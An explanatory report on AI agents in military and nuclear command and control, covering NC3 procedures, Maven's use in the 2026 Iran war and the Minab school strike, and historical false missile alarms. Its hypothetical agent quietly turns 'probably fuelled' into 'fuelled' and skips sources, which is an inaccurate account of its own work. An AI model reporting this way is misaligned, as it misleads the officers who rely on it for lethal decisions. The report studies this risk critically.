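# AI agents in military and nuclear command and control: the risks, the limits AI companies sought, and human control

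## Nuclear command and control and AI agents

Command and control consists of the people, procedures and systems that a commander uses to learn what is happening, decide what to do and direct forces. Computers have been part of it since the 1950s, when the American SAGE network linked air-defence radars to the centres that controlled fighters and anti-aircraft missiles. AI agents are much newer. An agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools and memory, so that it pursues a goal over many steps without a person approving each one. Military use of agents raises technical questions about how they behave in a crisis and how far a person can supervise them, and political questions about whether the military, the supplier, the legislature or the courts should set their limits. Nuclear weapons are the hardest case, because a mistake could kill millions of people within an hour and could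 not be undone.

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the network of warning sensors, planning tools, conferences and communication links through which a state directs its nuclear weapons. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, write that the American system lets the president make informed nuclear decisions that can be carried out under any circumstances. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that it comprises 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. The armed services added these systems piece by piece from the 1950s on, without an overall design, and many date from the Cold War.

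### From sensor to missile

The Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which since 2025 has also called itself the Department of War) divides NC3 into five functions: situation monitoring, planning, decision-making, force direction and force management. Force management is the daily work of training crews and keeping weapons ready. In an attack, the other four would work as a single chain.

The chain starts when satellites with infrared sensors detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust. Ground radars track the missile later in its flight. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, warning staff combine the sensor reports with intelligence, check the reports' validity (partly by voice calls to the sensor sites) and estimate how likely it is that an attack is in progress. They look for two independent sources that use different physical principles,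 typically infrared and radar, because a fault or optical effect that causes a false reading in one is unlikely to cause one in the other. For a missile or air attack on North America, the assessment also depends partly on the judgment of one officer, the commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command.

Planners prepare nuclear strike options long before a crisis. They choose targets, match weapons to them and estimate the damage. In a crisis, the head of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for nuclear operations, can present these options to the president, who discusses them with senior advisers in an emergency conference by telephone or video. Only the president can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and the president does not need the advisers' agreement.

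Once the president has chosen an option, the Pentagon's war room asks the president to prove their identity by reading from a set of codes. The war room then sends the launch order. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) describes an order half the length of a tweet that contains the launch time, the option to execute, the codes that unlock the weapons, and codes that prove the order is genuine. Crews in silos, submarines and bombers compare the last set of codes with ones they already hold, then carry out the order.

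### Always and never

Nuclear weapons must always work when the president orders their use, even after an attack has wrecked half the command network, and must never work otherwise, whether through accident, theft or a rogue officer. The political scientist Peter Feaver has called this the always/never dilemma. The blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* reproduces a passage in which Scott Sagan argued that political leaders had in effect asked the military for the impossible.

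Most measures that serve one demand weaken the other. A lock that opens only with a code from headquarters will stop a rogue crew, but it will also stop a loyal crew if headquarters is destroyed before it can send the code. One remedy is to delegate launch authority in advance. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, reported that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s American commanders could order nuclear retaliation themselves if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Delegation serves the "always" demand but weakens the "never" demand. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that letting lower-level commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis makes nuclear use more likely, even if neither side crosses the other's declared red lines.

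Warning systems involve a similar trade-off. A sensor network that reports every faint sign of a launch will sometimes report launches that did not happen, but waiting for certainty leaves people less time to respond. The Nautilus Institute analysed a partly declassified STRATCOM instruction and found that US doctrine for regional missile warning accepts the possibility of some false warnings in exchange for time to alert forces.

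### The timeline of an attack

A missile fired from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States. Blair, who studied nuclear command for decades, worked out how the American system would use that half hour if the president chose to fire back before the warheads landed.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the rocket plume |
| 4 | Warning teams report their confidence that the threat is real: none, medium or high |
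| 4 to 9 | At medium or high confidence, officers notify the president and dial in the advisers they can reach |
| 9 to 10 | The STRATCOM commander briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10 to 15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight, and warning teams confirm the attack |
| 10 to 17 | The president hears updates and deliberates |
| 17 to 17.5 | The president names an option and proves identity |
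| 18 to 20 | The war room writes and sends the launch order |
| 20 to 22 | Crews check the order, unlock the missiles and send launch signals |
| 22 to 27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27 to 30 | The first Russian warheads explode in the United States |
| 35 to 40 | American submarines begin to launch |

The president gets a one-minute briefing and about seven minutes to think. This is consistent with the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on the command of nuclear forces, which estimates less than ten minutes. The radar check happens during those minutes. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, write that the American system raises an alert only when two independent kinds of sensor agree. In Blair's sequence, though, the president is on the line before the ground radars have detected anything, and radar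 confirmation could come as late as two minutes before the decision.

Launch on warning means launching after an attack is detected but before it lands. American officials usually call it "launch under attack". The main arguments for it are that the silos cannot move and Russia knows where they are, and that the first warheads could also destroy the president's means of giving orders. Submarines at sea are much harder to find, so their missiles can wait until minute 35. Records published by the National Security Archive (2019) show that the option entered American war plans under Presidents Carter and Reagan.

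A president has never been obliged to launch nuclear weapons before incoming missiles land. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress ordered, stresses that a president can always decline to fire and keep gathering information. It recommends keeping the ability to launch promptly, because an enemy who knows about it has less to gain from striking first. It also acknowledges that a president with only minutes to decide has less time to understand the situation, weigh alternatives and consult anyone, and so is more likely to make a mistake. *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (Winnefeld, 2019) argues instead that a delayed response would make everyone safer. The timing matters because, as the arms control analyst Jeffrey Lewis notes, a president cannot countermand a launch order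 after learning a few minutes later that the alarm was false.

The Soviet Union designed its command system around the same half hour of warning. Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995), in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, interviewed General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces. He said that satellites would give about 30 minutes' notice, but that commanders would not treat an attack as confirmed until radar also detected it, about 14 minutes before impact. An order from Moscow then took 13 seconds to reach every launch site, so leaders could use nearly all the remaining time to decide, though this was still little more than ten minutes.

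### Perimeter

Soviet planners also worried that no leader would survive to give the order, so they developed Perimeter, often called Dead Hand. It is the best-known example of automation placed close to a nuclear launch.

Blair pieced together how it worked from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it. In a crisis, the general staff would send a radio bunker a message containing part of the codes that unlock the missiles. The bunker could then act alone. If its instruments detected both a loss of communications with the general staff and nuclear explosions nearby, the system would compose a launch order and radio it to special command rockets up to 600 miles away. Those rockets would fly over the missile fields for half an hour, transmitting the launch signal directly to the missiles and bypassing the local crews. In a test on 13 November 1984, one such rocket relayed an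 order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which launched towards Kamchatka.

Sources still disagree about how much of this happened without people. Korobushin said that nobody needed to push a button, but that the system stayed off except in a crisis. Blair's sources described a small team in the bunker that had to carry out certain mechanical procedures. Viktor Surikov, who led the design of the automatic trigger, told Hines and colleagues that the Soviet Union never built it because the chief of the general staff rejected it on Korobushin's advice. The journalist David Hoffman, in ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, also says that the Soviets considered a fully automatic system and rejected it. Most likely, Perimeter automated almost everything and left a few people in the bunker, but none of these accounts establishes how free those people were to refuse.

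According to Hoffman, Perimeter was built partly to relieve the pressure to launch on warning. A leader who is sure that retaliation will follow in any case can wait out a doubtful warning. On this view, automating steps close to launch gave leaders more time to decide.

### Four kinds of software

Perimeter ran on fixed rules, as does much of today's missile warning, where software raises an alert when a heat signature or trajectory passes a threshold engineers have set. The same input always gives the same output, and an engineer can read the rule, test it and predict what will set it off. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, observe that nuclear planners have historically preferred such systems for that reason.

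Engineers train a machine-learning classifier on labelled examples, such as radar tracks of warheads and decoys, instead of writing a rule for it. Training adjusts the program until it sorts the examples well, and the program then gives each new track a label or a score. It can outperform any rule a person could write, but it can also fail badly on a track unlike those in its training data. Still, its output comes from a short fixed list, so testers can at least count its errors.

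A language model is a large program that learned to predict what comes next in text by training on vast amounts of it. It answers questions in ordinary language and isn't limited to a fixed list of answers. It can give different answers to the same question, and its false statements can be as fluent as its true ones. But if the model only answers questions, its answers have no effect on the world until somebody reads them and acts on them.

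An agent takes away that pause. It has five parts:

- a model, usually a language model;
- instructions, which state the goal and the limits;
- tools, meaning other programs that the model can operate, such as a database search or a messaging system;
- memory, where it stores notes and earlier results;
- a loop that ties these together.

On each turn of the loop, the model reads the instructions and the notes so far, then writes a request to use a tool. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result, and the loop repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished. Mishra and Reiner describe the field as moving towards such agents, which plan and carry out long chains of work by themselves, while the AI in NC3 by 2025 was still mostly narrow, built for single functions.

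### One task, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a watch officer at a regional headquarters has twenty minutes to find out whether a foreign missile brigade is preparing to launch. The officer asks an agent that can search four databases: satellite imagery reports, intercepted signals, the brigade's past movements, and a calendar of known exercises. Combining sources like these is ordinary decision support, in which software informs or recommends and a person decides.

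The agent first retrieves the last 48 hours of imagery. Six months of imagery would have shown that the brigade leaves its garrison every month. The search returns 140 reports, too many to read closely in the time available, so the agent ranks them by title and opens twenty. Two of them disagree on the number of launch vehicles in the field, and the agent keeps the later count. The signals database times out, and after two more attempts the agent goes on without it. In its notes, the agent shortens "vehicles probably fuelled" to "vehicles fuelled", and every later step relies on the note. The evidence then looks consistent, so the agent ends the search without opening the exercise calendar.

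What reaches the officer is one clear page, with sources, rating a launch as likely.

Human analysts make defensible choices like these all day, but the officer can ask an analyst what was left out and probably knows from experience how far to trust the answer. With fixed-rule software, engineers made the equivalent choices months earlier and tested them. Here the model made them during the task and might make them differently on a second run. A log of every step probably exists, but reading it would take longer than the twenty minutes the agent was meant to save.

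The tools in this example can only read information. If the officer's headquarters adds one that can redirect a satellite or send an alert to another command, the loop stays the same, but the word "fuelled" can cause forces to move before anyone has read the page.

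## Military and nuclear uses of AI in 2025 and 2026

The closest real counterpart to that headquarters agent is the Maven Smart System, an intelligence and targeting platform that the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. American conventional forces used it to help choose targets in the war on Iran that began in February 2026. As far as outsiders can tell, nuclear forces have adopted AI far more slowly.

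### How Maven turns sensor data into targets

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded more video than its analysts could watch. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* illustrates the problem with a commercial example: one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day's images from Maxar's satellites. Google worked on the project at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir became the main industry partner.

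Maven puts data including drone video, radar, intercepted signals and the positions of friendly forces on one map. At Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, it drew on 179 sources in 2024. Computer-vision models search the images and draw a yellow box around each possible target. Analysts are responsible for checking the labels. Once a user selects a target, another program ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could hit it by factors such as time to strike, distance and fuel. The user chooses one, orders the strike without leaving the program, and watches the result through the same sensor feeds.

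Staff used to do this work with eight or nine separate systems, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of rigour, but its evidence concerns speed and manpower and includes no error rates.

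Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Palantir says the number doubles every six months, which would put it at roughly 80,000 in May 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) describes a March memo that made Maven a "program of record", which gives it stable funding.

### What language models add

Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude, Anthropic's language model, to classified networks. Claude then became the language model inside Maven. A former technology chief of the programme said that such models can take in thousands of detections from the vision software, find patterns over time, and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders can use the combined system to list targets by type, such as radar stations or senior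 commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. After a strike, the system can process damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

An official at the Pentagon's imagery agency estimated that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. The estimate is weak evidence for the exact figure because it comes from an anonymous source in a journalist's book.

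Some of this software fits the definition of an agent, at least as its supplier describes it. Palantir's documentation, which CSIS reviewed, lists a product called Maven Agent Studio that gives users assistants equipped with tools and an organisation's own data. In March 2026 Palantir published an example in which an agent received drone detections and recommended next steps. These descriptions don't show how many steps an agent may take without approval, or whether anyone has used one in combat.

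### The agent projects of January 2026

The Pentagon wants to go further. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy, published under the name of the Department of War (2026), that set up seven "pace-setting projects". Two of them are explicitly about agents:

- Agent Network is to develop agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.
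- Enterprise Agents is to work out how to build and deploy agents quickly for office work.

Other projects in the strategy could supply what agents need. GenAI.mil is meant to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading AI models at all classification levels. Ender's Foundry is meant to speed up AI-based simulation, and Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology companies to test new ways of fighting. Project Grant is meant to turn deterrence from "static postures" into "dynamic pressure", but the strategy doesn't explain what that means. The strategy's public text never mentions nuclear weapons, though it refers to further initiatives in classified annexes.

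Hegseth wanted the first demonstrations within six months, and new models available to the military within 30 days of their public release. That leaves little time to test a model before soldiers depend on it. The strategy states openly that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is how closely a model's behaviour matches what people intend). It also called for contract terms permitting "any lawful use", which later led to the dispute with Anthropic.

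Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) counts this as the Pentagon's third such strategy in four years. A signed order is good evidence of what the department intends, but it doesn't show that agents now manage battles.

### The war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used Maven to help hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets hit in 38 days. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, written by a US Air Force officer, cites a claim by Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. Another commander said AI helped get threat warnings to aircrews in two or three seconds instead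 of twenty or thirty minutes.

It is unclear how many of the 13,000 targets came from software. The Decoder writes that Claude, working within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. That is a much stronger claim than saying Maven helped to strike them, since planners could have listed many of them long before the war. The military itself may not be able to tell. *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (Airwars, 2026) reports that a spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether particular airstrikes had used AI.

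Claude may not have been the only language model involved. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the administration, while defending one of Elon Musk's data centres in court, said it had also used Grok, the model from Musk's company xAI, for strikes on Iran.

The pace did not bring a quick victory. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that his forces had mostly run out of listed targets, but the war was still going on in late November. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said that leaders had confused speed and scale with military success. He also doubted that people could properly review targets in the time they had.

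### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in March that at least 175 people had died. O'Connor gives a later figure of 156, including 120 children.

Press reports broadly agree that the underlying mistake was outdated American targeting data, which still showed the school's site as military although it no longer was. The Chinese news portal 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), which relays American press reports, adds that satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database.

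Accounts of AI's part in the strike changed over the year. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people working from old information. Officials also told *The New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. In May, Klare described a preliminary Central Command assessment that the school had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision.

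In September, coverage put more emphasis on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (International Business Times UK, 2026) described an unreleased Pentagon review that reportedly blamed outdated intelligence, cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, attributed the same findings to a Bloomberg investigation that cited officials involved in the review. The September stories probably all draw on that investigation, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

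The March and September accounts can both be right. Old data could have made the school look like a target, and nobody may have caught the mistake because staff relied on software. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information, according to 凤凰网. Palantir's spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. If both statements are accurate, some staff were relying on a check that Palantir did not think it was providing.

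No public evidence shows whether Claude handled this target. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role Claude had played. A supplier can evidently know very little about how a military customer uses its model.

The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November, almost nine months after the strike. Members of Congress demanded them on 13 July, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). Three days later, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) cited three sources who said that the inquiry had been with a military command for months and that leaders had held off on ordering a standard review of the intelligence. Public information about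 AI's role in Minab therefore comes mostly from unnamed officials.

### AI inside nuclear command and control

Evidence on nuclear forces is scarcer and older. The most detailed public account is the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which summarises an unclassified workshop of 30 nuclear and AI specialists, some of them from government, in February 2025. General Anthony Cotton, then commander of Strategic Command, gave its position in a statement submitted to the Senate in March 2025, and *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) quotes the relevant passage. The most recent assessment is *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026), an interview from June.

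| Part of NC3 | What public sources report | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Warning sensors | AI helps process signals and detect attacks | In use, according to the Federation of American Scientists |
| Data fusion | Rule-based software combines data from several command centres; machine learning is probably under study | Rule-based software in use |
| Planning | AI could help draw up and compare strike options | Discussed; workshop participants rated it higher risk |
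| Maintenance | AI could predict faults and help manage forces | Discussed; participants saw little risk |
| Communications | AI could verify identities and signals; work on AI for cybersecurity is under way | Cybersecurity in progress, according to Scharre and Depp; the rest discussed |

The AI in the first two rows is mostly what the Federation of American Scientists calls "classic AI", meaning programs that follow rules written by people. The federation's participants counted early warning as low-stakes partly for that reason. They became more worried when they considered adding generative AI, which includes language models, because invented data could mislead the people reading it.

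Planning worried them for another reason, the lack of data. A useful planning model would need large amounts of data about both sides' forces, based on reality rather than theory. Two nuclear-armed states have never fought a nuclear war, so the most important part of that data doesn't exist.

Cotton's statement is about intentions. He wrote that Strategic Command "will use" AI and machine learning "to enable and accelerate human decision-making", and he saw opportunities to bring them into the nuclear systems architecture. He also promised a human "in the loop", meaning that a person must approve an action before it happens. The promise covers every action "critical to informing and executing" a presidential decision on nuclear use, so it includes the information that reaches the president as well as the launch order. But Cotton did not define "critical" or distinguish a fixed-rule program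 from a language model.

No public evidence shows a language-model agent inside the NC3 of the United States or any other country. There is some reason to think the American system had none in early 2025. Much of it was too old to run modern AI, and according to the workshop's summary, it was unclear whether the government was even considering generative AI. Scharre and Depp say that in June 2026 nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" to other military uses. But most of what happens in NC3 is secret, and the detailed account in the table is nearly two years old, so a trial on a classified network could have taken place without becoming public.

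### China and Russia

Even less is public about America's main nuclear rivals. In *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, Nazir and Imtiaz (2026) write that the United States, China and Russia are all rapidly integrating AI into their nuclear infrastructure. Their Chinese examples are ship-management software, language models that evaluate threat patterns, and uncrewed vehicles. None of these is a nuclear command system. They also attribute a very similar list, from the same research paper, to India, so they may have mixed up the two countries.

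The Russian examples cited are hypersonic missiles and anti-satellite weapons, which could shorten the time available to respond to an attack but do not put AI in command. Perimeter, which follows fixed rules, remains the best-documented Russian case. China publicly agreed with the United States in November 2024 that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons.

Ignorance about a rival's systems can be dangerous in itself. The workshop's participants feared that governments would assume the worst, for example that the rival had connected its early warning system directly to an automated launch system.

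### The indirect route into nuclear decisions

AI can influence a nuclear decision without being part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Warning staff weigh sensor reports alongside intelligence, which can come from organisations that use AI every day. Maven's users already include parts of the intelligence community and the Joint Staff, which supports the most senior US officers.

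The earlier example of the missile brigade shows how this could happen. An agent at a regional headquarters reports that the brigade's vehicles are fuelled and that a launch is likely, and the headquarters passes this assessment up the chain of command. Two hours later, an infrared satellite picks up an ambiguous flash near the brigade. Warning staff who have read the assessment are more likely to believe that the flash is a missile. The agent's shortened note has changed what the president hears, even though nobody has added AI to the nuclear system and the president still makes the decision.

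Conventional strikes could also lead to nuclear escalation. The workshop's participants discussed "entanglement", in which conventional and nuclear forces share equipment or command systems, so an attack on one can look like an attack on the other. American forces struck more than 2,000 command-and-control targets in Iran, which has no known nuclear weapons. A nuclear-armed opponent might run both kinds of forces from the same headquarters. Software that ranks targets by military value could rank that headquarters near the top, and the database might not record its nuclear role, just as the targeting data for Minab did not record a school.

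India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, have already come close to this situation. An Indian officer said that India used an AI targeting system with 94 per cent accuracy in its May 2025 conflict with Pakistan. Nazir and Imtiaz calculate that, at that rate, one strike in seventeen could be wrong. They warn that a single mistaken hit on a weapon system with both conventional and nuclear roles could have irreversible consequences.

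Conventional and nuclear command systems may also become more closely connected. Through Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), the Pentagon is trying to link sensors, commanders and weapons across all the services. Maven is now a core component of that effort, and Hays writes that the modernization of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) must align with it. Strategic Command may already use Maven. Bloomberg Government reports that every combatant command, the top level of American operational headquarters, uses it, but describes these commands as regional theatres. Strategic Command isn't regional, so the report may not include it. CJADC2 is unfinished, and in April 2025 congressional auditors found that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide it.

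Human analysts have always made mistakes that could travel up the same chain, but many headquarters could end up using the same model and sharing its faults. Missile warning guards against a shared fault by checking infrared satellites against radar. Intelligence reports have no such protection if one language model has summarised both the satellite photographs and the intercepted signals. If the model made the same mistake in both summaries, an officer would see two sources in agreement.

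## False warnings and the time to decide

Two reports that agree because one model wrote both would do most harm in missile warning, where nearly every alarm is false and staff have only minutes to find out. Critics of AI in nuclear command build their main argument on those two facts:

1. Nuclear attacks are extremely rare, so almost every warning of one is false.
2. Staff therefore need separate evidence before they can believe a warning.
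3. AI can make a weak assessment look certain, and can make one piece of evidence look like two.
4. AI also speeds up analysis, which can leave people less time to notice a mistake.
5. So AI makes it likelier that a leader will launch nuclear weapons in response to an attack that isn't happening.

A long documentary record supports the claims about false warnings, but those about AI rest mostly on reasoning about systems that no government has shown in public.

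### The alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

In the late 1970s, American warning staff handled suspicious signals in up to three conference calls. Duty officers held the first. More senior officers joined a second if the signal might mean a threat to North America, and the president would join a third if the threat persisted. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, counted 147 first calls about possible threats in the 18 months to June 1980, four of which led to a second call. None of the signals came from an attack, and nobody had ever convened the third call.

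On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack from a software test got into NORAD's live system and appeared on screens there, at the Pentagon, and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Their displays matched only because they were all showing the same exercise. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) forwarded the explanation that Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote for President Carter. SAC and the Pentagon also had direct feeds from the sensors, and within a minute officers noticed that the satellites and radars were detecting nothing, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. They judged the alarm false in under six minutes. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post still took off, though the president was not aboard, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

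On 3 June 1980 a faulty 46-cent circuit began writing the digit 2 into NORAD messages that gave the number of incoming missiles and should have contained only zeros. The screen at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles, then 200, and bomber crews started their engines. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), the Pentagon's screen at one point showed 220 land-based missiles as having already landed. Hart and Goldwater list the signs of an error: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. The fault came back three days later, and a software patch meant to catch it did not do so immediately.

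The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 was harder to dismiss because the sensor itself was wrong. A satellite reported one missile launch from the United States, then four more. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think the satellite, the sun and an American missile field had lined up so that high clouds reflected sunlight into the infrared sensor. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, reasoned that nobody starts a war with just five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellites, and ground radar showed nothing, though Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016) notes that radar could not have detected real missiles until minutes later. He called it a false alarm while putting the odds at 50-50, according to Washington Monthly's *Russia's Antiquated Nuclear Warning System Jeopardizes Us All* (2022).

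*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes more safeguards against a mistaken launch than popular accounts suggest when they credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. The alarm could have started the chain of decisions that leads to a launch, but Soviet leaders would first have sent a preliminary command, which only switched on the launch network, and would then normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Russia's published doctrine has since moved closer to launch on warning. The 2020 version allows nuclear use on "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are on their way, although Podvig suspects that the basic procedures haven't changed.

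Experts also disagree about how reassuring the American cases are. Hart and Goldwater insisted that the United States was in no way close to nuclear war in June 1980. The GAO, Congress's auditor, wrote in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that the false messages had nearly caused an international crisis. Scott Sagan, in criticism summarised by the National Security Archive, points out that officers might have reacted quite differently if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same time, or if relations had been worse.

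### What one alarm is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is one in a million. A sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. The true figures are secret or unknown, but the record of 1979 and 1980 suggests that this sensor is a very good one. When its alarm sounds, how likely is an attack to be under way?

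In a hypothetical 100 million days, attacks happen on 100, and the sensor detects 99 of them. On the remaining days it gives about 10,000 false alarms. So only 99 of 10,099 alarms are real, or about 1 per cent.

A second sensor of the same quality, whose errors are independent of the first's, would confirm 98 of the 99 attacks. It would give a false alarm on only one of the 10,000 days when the first sensor did. When both alarms sound, the chance of a real attack is therefore 98 in 99.

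The result no longer holds if the sensors share a weakness. If the second sensor repeats half of the first one's false alarms, the 98 real attacks are mixed in with 5,000 false ones.

| Which alarms sound (illustrative figures) | Real attacks | False alarms | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 99 | 10,000 | about 1% |
| Two sensors with independent errors | 98 | 1 | about 99% |
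| Two sensors; the second repeats half of the first's false alarms | 98 | 5,000 | about 2% |
| Two sensors; the second repeats one in a hundred | 98 | 100 | about 50% |

The bottom row matters most in practice. Sensors that share only one false alarm in a hundred look independent in almost any test, but when they agree on a warning, it is no more likely to be real than false.

American warning staff check infrared satellites against radars to avoid this kind of shared error. The sunlit clouds that probably triggered the Soviet satellite's false alarm in 1983 could not have produced a radar track. In October 1979 a radar misidentified an old rocket body falling out of orbit as a submarine-launched missile, but the object had no burning engine for a satellite to detect.

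Physical differences between sensors also give engineers a reason to believe a false-alarm rate that is too low to test. In the example, two independent sensors would both give a false alarm on the same day about once in 270,000 years. The only grounds for believing that figure are that the sensors work on different principles and that nobody can think of a cause that would fool both.

Even then, having two sensors does not stop people or software from misinterpreting a real missile. In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and one seemed at first to be heading for the United States. A satellite and a radar could both have tracked that missile accurately without preventing the mistake.

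### How agents could remove the independence

Agents could undo this protection even if the sensors themselves are unchanged. If one agent summarises a command post's satellite data and another summarises its radar data, the two summaries could share a model's faults, just as intelligence summaries can. If both agents consult the same intelligence database, one wrong entry can skew both assessments. And if one agent can read the other's notes, it may largely copy the other's assessment.

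The officer's screen would still show two assessments from two kinds of sensor, with no sign that their agreement now meant a probability of 2 or 50 per cent instead of 99. How often two such agents would repeat each other's errors in missile warning is unknown, but the table suggests that even occasional repetition would make their agreement much less reliable.

AI agents could also remove the clues that exposed past false warnings. In 1980 the false data was visibly inconsistent, with missiles that appeared and disappeared and had already landed. A language model can turn conflicting numbers into a consistent account, much as the agent in the missile-brigade example kept the later vehicle count and continued. Officers in 1979 caught the error because raw sensor data reached them by a separate path. If an agent summarises that data as well, officers will have no raw data to check the warning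 against.

Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force general who once ran Project Maven, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that small errors could grow as they pass from one connected system to the next, and that leaders might not know AI had shaped what they were reading. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, which would at least let an officer ask whether two reports came from the same model. He argues from experience, though, and presents no measurements.

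### False certainty, missing data and deception

Even a well-engineered classifier can greatly overstate the probability that an alarm is real. Nobody has real nuclear attacks to train it on, so its builders have to simulate them. If they make half of the training examples attacks, the program's scores will fit a world in which half of all days bring an attack. With the error rates of the single sensor above, it would rate an alarm as 99.99 per cent likely to be real, when the correct figure is about 1 per cent. Engineers could correct the score if they knew how rare attacks are, but nobody knows this. An officer with a few minutes left is unlikely to ask about the training set, especially given automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output against other evidence.

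The shortage of data affects missile warning less than nuclear planning. Both superpowers have watched each other's missile tests for decades, so a program can at least learn from real examples what a launch looks like. Mishra and Reiner still list scarce military training data as a limit on these systems, and say engineers have yet to make them resistant to deliberate manipulation.

Deception matters because how people interpret an alarm depends on what they already believe. In the example, if leaders think a crisis has raised the daily chance of attack to one in a thousand, a single alarm from the same sensor means a 91 per cent chance of a real attack. The reasoning is sound, but the result now depends almost entirely on the one-in-a-thousand estimate, which comes from intelligence and politics. In 1979, existing beliefs favoured caution. Tensions were low, so staff were sceptical from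 the start, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*.

An adversary, or a third party that wanted a war between two others, could try to raise the estimate. Shanahan's examples are fake audio or video of political and military leaders, and disinformation written by language models to distort warning indicators. Even without hijacking an agent, a deceiver can plant matching falsehoods in several channels at once, which accidents seldom do. An adversary could also cause repeated false alarms until staff stop believing them. Brown already feared in 1980 that repeated accidental false alarms would cause people to ignore a real one.

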